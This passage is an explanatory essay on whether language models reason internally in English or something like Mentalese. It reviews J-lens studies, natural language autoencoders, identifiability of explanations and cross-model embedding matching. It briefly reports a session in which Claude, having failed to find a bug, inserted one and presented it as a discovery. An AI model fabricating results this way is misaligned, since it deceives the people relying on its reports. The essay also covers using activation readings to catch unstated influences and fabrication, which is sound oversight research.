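The evidence that models use English internally therefore concerns vocabulary at most. A good test would use a distinction that English words don't make. French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, German has "wissen" and "kennen", and English uses "know" for both. If a model translates these verbs correctly from French into German, its middle layers must carry more than the English word "know". They might carry an English-like label with something added, like Harman's numbered word senses, or a concept for which "know" is the nearest English word. As with Harman's and Pylyshyn's views, it isn't obvious that these hypotheses differ.

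Some models also use English in the text they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Given a task in another language, they often translated it into English, planned in English and then answered. When the researchers removed the translation tool and adjusted for differences in length, the agents behaved less consistently across languages, and consistency fell most for the models that had relied most on English. Two models failed more than 99% of the time to follow a direct instruction about which language to use. This is clearer evidence of reasoning in English than any lens reading, but it concerns written text, and nobody doubted that models could use English there.

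### Two ways to add

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model added two numbers and found that it didn't use the schoolbook method it described when asked.

At school, we learn to add 47 and 28 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 1, 4 and 2 to get 7. A network could instead do two calculations at once. One estimates that the sum is between 70 and 79, and the other uses only the last digits, 7 and 8, to find that the sum ends in 5. Only 75 fits both, so the network gets the answer without carrying. If asked how it got the answer, it may still describe carrying the 1, because that is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from.

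The two methods are behaviourally equivalent if they always give the right sum, so the answers alone could not have shown which one the model used. The description also comes after the answer, whereas written reasoning comes before it. If the model had first written "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" and then used that line, the line would have accurately described one step, but not how the model got from 7 and 8 to 15.

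Claude's activations sometimes follow the order taught in school. Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The J-lens showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. So a model can go through a calculation in the expected order and still do each part in an unexpected way. Similarly, a person who writes out every step of a long sum may be unable to say how she knows that 7 + 8 is 15.

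### How much of the computation the words cover

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a model's activations that a few J-lens words can describe. They usually allowed up to 25 words at a time. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance, which measures how much they differ from one moment to another.

This differs from the J-space's share of the computation, because a small signal can have a large effect. To measure the effect, the researchers recorded a pattern for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about it. They split each pattern into its J-space part, which held only 6% or 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one part of the pattern for its choice with the same part of the pattern for another sport. Swapping the J-space parts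 put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

The J-space also matters for steps that never appear in the model's output. On 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space part of the unstated step changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the step did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

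Claude hardly uses the J-space for routine tasks. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. To write, the model must have used other information about the language that the replacement didn't affect.

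The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each word, over a range of layers. With the widest range, the model could answer almost none of the questions with a hidden step, but it did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model then writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about memory and is good evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer.

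The J-lens can also pick up things the text omits. In one session, Claude had failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. As it wrote the word "add", the lens showed "fake", before any word about deception appeared in the text. In another experiment, the researchers started the model's answer with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

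A word in the lens isn't a complete thought, though. "Fake" might represent an intention to deceive, a worry about deceiving or just the topic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. It might show "dog", "bite" and "man" whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. So these results can't show whether the model's medium has a sentence-like structure, which is what a believer in Mentalese would want to know.

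### What critics say about the J-space

Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose activations anyone can inspect, and is convinced that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results. He regards the J-lens as a rough way of reading it. On some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unstated intermediate step. The model may have skipped that step, for example by combining a general idea of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital to get "Paris" without first identifying France. Nanda also warns that when a model writes at length, suppressing a word may change its behaviour simply because it no longer writes that word.

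Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that Claude has a set of states it can report and use flexibly, but they are less sure that these states belong to a single system. The lens picks out anything that makes words more likely, so it might collect states that have little else in common. They also point out that the vocabulary has separate entries for "dog", "DOG" and "chien". The model may instead have one state for dogs in general, and others for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Those last two would give it some of the structure that the lens misses.

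The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious by making it available throughout the brain. Hoel says that a theory reduced to what a system can report is trivial, and that the method has reportability built into it. The newsletter axrlab reports another of Hoel's criticisms, that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues also say.

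Hoel's objection is a reason not to treat the reports as a discovery about consciousness, but it is weaker against the result about spiders. The method looked for states that make the model output "spider", so it was bound to find them. Nothing in the method guaranteed that swapping them would also change the number of legs in the model's answer.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, are more enthusiastic. They note that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with a few strong values among many weak ones. They would expect this from a system of continuous numbers that imitates separate symbols, as they believe the human brain does. The pattern would be some evidence for something like Mentalese, although it could also come from a system with separate symbols but no grammar.

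### Turning activations into sentences

Since a list of words leaves out how they fit together, researchers have tried to translate activations into whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers put the activations into a prompt where words would normally go and added a question in English. For training, they used questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the ones whose activations were recorded.

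*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into an English description. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

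A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that it explains the activation well. If the two models both used "Tuesday" to mean rain, the reconstruction would be just as close. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the developers first trained both models on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation, because training was otherwise unstable. This encourages the use of ordinary English, but it may also teach the verbalizer to describe the preceding text instead of what the model is computing.

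*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related experiment by Chalnev, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so "a French story about a boat" might single out an activation without indicating how the model will continue the story. Chalnev drew a similar conclusion, and found that simpler methods were better at classifying the same activations.

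*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training doesn't reduce the rate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour, but unsupported details became more common.

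Chen thinks part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes only one guess. Suppose one description fits activations of 2 and 4 equally often, while another fits 3 three-quarters of the time and is otherwise split evenly between 1 and 5. For both, the best single guess is 3 and the average squared error is 1, so training doesn't favor the accurate description. Chen's alternative rewards a description for predicting the whole range of activations that fit it. In tests on three families of models, this limited the growth of unsupported details and kept the descriptions useful.

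A stronger check is whether the description reveals something the investigator already knows but the text doesn't show. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could show that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. These tests bear directly on whether written reasoning is faithful, because they check the activations for influences the text may leave out. All the scores improved early in training, but long training made some of them worse. Using activations from several layers and positions helped.

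Researchers can also alter the activation and see whether the description changes with it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for phrases of several words. It keeps the list of candidate phrases fixed, swaps one internal state for another, and checks whether the ranking of the phrases changes to match the new state. If a method kept proposing the same phrase after the swap, it would be relying on something other than the state.

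Even a description that passed all these checks would be a translation of the activation into words, and it wouldn't show that the activation was itself a sentence. A photograph of a wet street contains no words, but a person can describe it well enough for an artist to draw something similar.

### Whether only one explanation fits

Anyone who opened either counting machine could see whether it had two states or four, but looking inside a neural network may not show which explanation of how it works is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. In small trained networks, it found many incompatible explanations that met even strict standards, which required that changing an internal state have the predicted effect.

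A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on could work in different ways. It might check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. These methods use different intermediate results. To test for either method, an investigator has to decide which units carry each intermediate result and which of their values count as "yes". The study found that different parts of a network could each account for its behaviour, and that the same part could fit more than one interpretation.

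Anyone who interprets the signs of the Voynich manuscript too freely has the same problem, and the remedy is similar. An investigator can fix her interpretation of the units before testing it on new inputs, or require the same interpretation to work for many tasks. We can run more tests on a large model than on a network with two switches, but we can also assign meanings to its parts in far more ways, so we can't assume that the problem disappears with size.

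Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation can fit a network well or badly in a well-defined sense. Their view is compatible with the less optimistic one if several explanations can fit equally well. They also treat the research's success as dependent on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism.

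The exchange of "spider" for "ant" shows that some part of the activations affected the number of legs the model gave, whichever larger explanation is right. A claim that the model uses rules for combining symbols is much less certain, because an account without such rules might predict the same effects.

### Matching two models without a dictionary

Dyer's method decoded movements from brain activity by matching the shapes of two clouds of dots. Researchers have tried something similar with language models and other networks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which translates between two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, without needing any text that both models have embedded. Once vec2vec has translated an unknown model's embedding into a familiar model's space, existing methods can recover some of the text.

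Matching two spaces can work only if they have similar shapes. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) tested models from fields including medicine, chemistry, astronomy and language. Similarity of shape explained 69% of the variation in how well the matching worked. Many pairs were similar enough for a rough match, but pairs with little in common remained difficult to match.

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) works out when there is only one correct way to match two models' representations. Suppose each model represents three things as the corners of a triangle. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5 in both models, one triangle fits onto the other in only one way. If all the sides are equal, it fits in six ways, and the shape alone doesn't show which corner is which. If the three things occur with different frequencies, those frequencies may still identify the corners.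 In general, the match is unique only if every rotation, reflection or other rearrangement that preserves distances changes the distribution of the data.

The distances between things must also match in the two models. They may not match if the models were trained for different goals. If three things form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 4, 4 and 4 in the other, there is no correct fit.

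A successful match shows that the two media can be translated into each other, at least for the things the models represent, but it doesn't show what any point means. Two people could perfectly align the maps in two unlabelled atlases and still not know which dot was Paris until somebody told them the name of one town.
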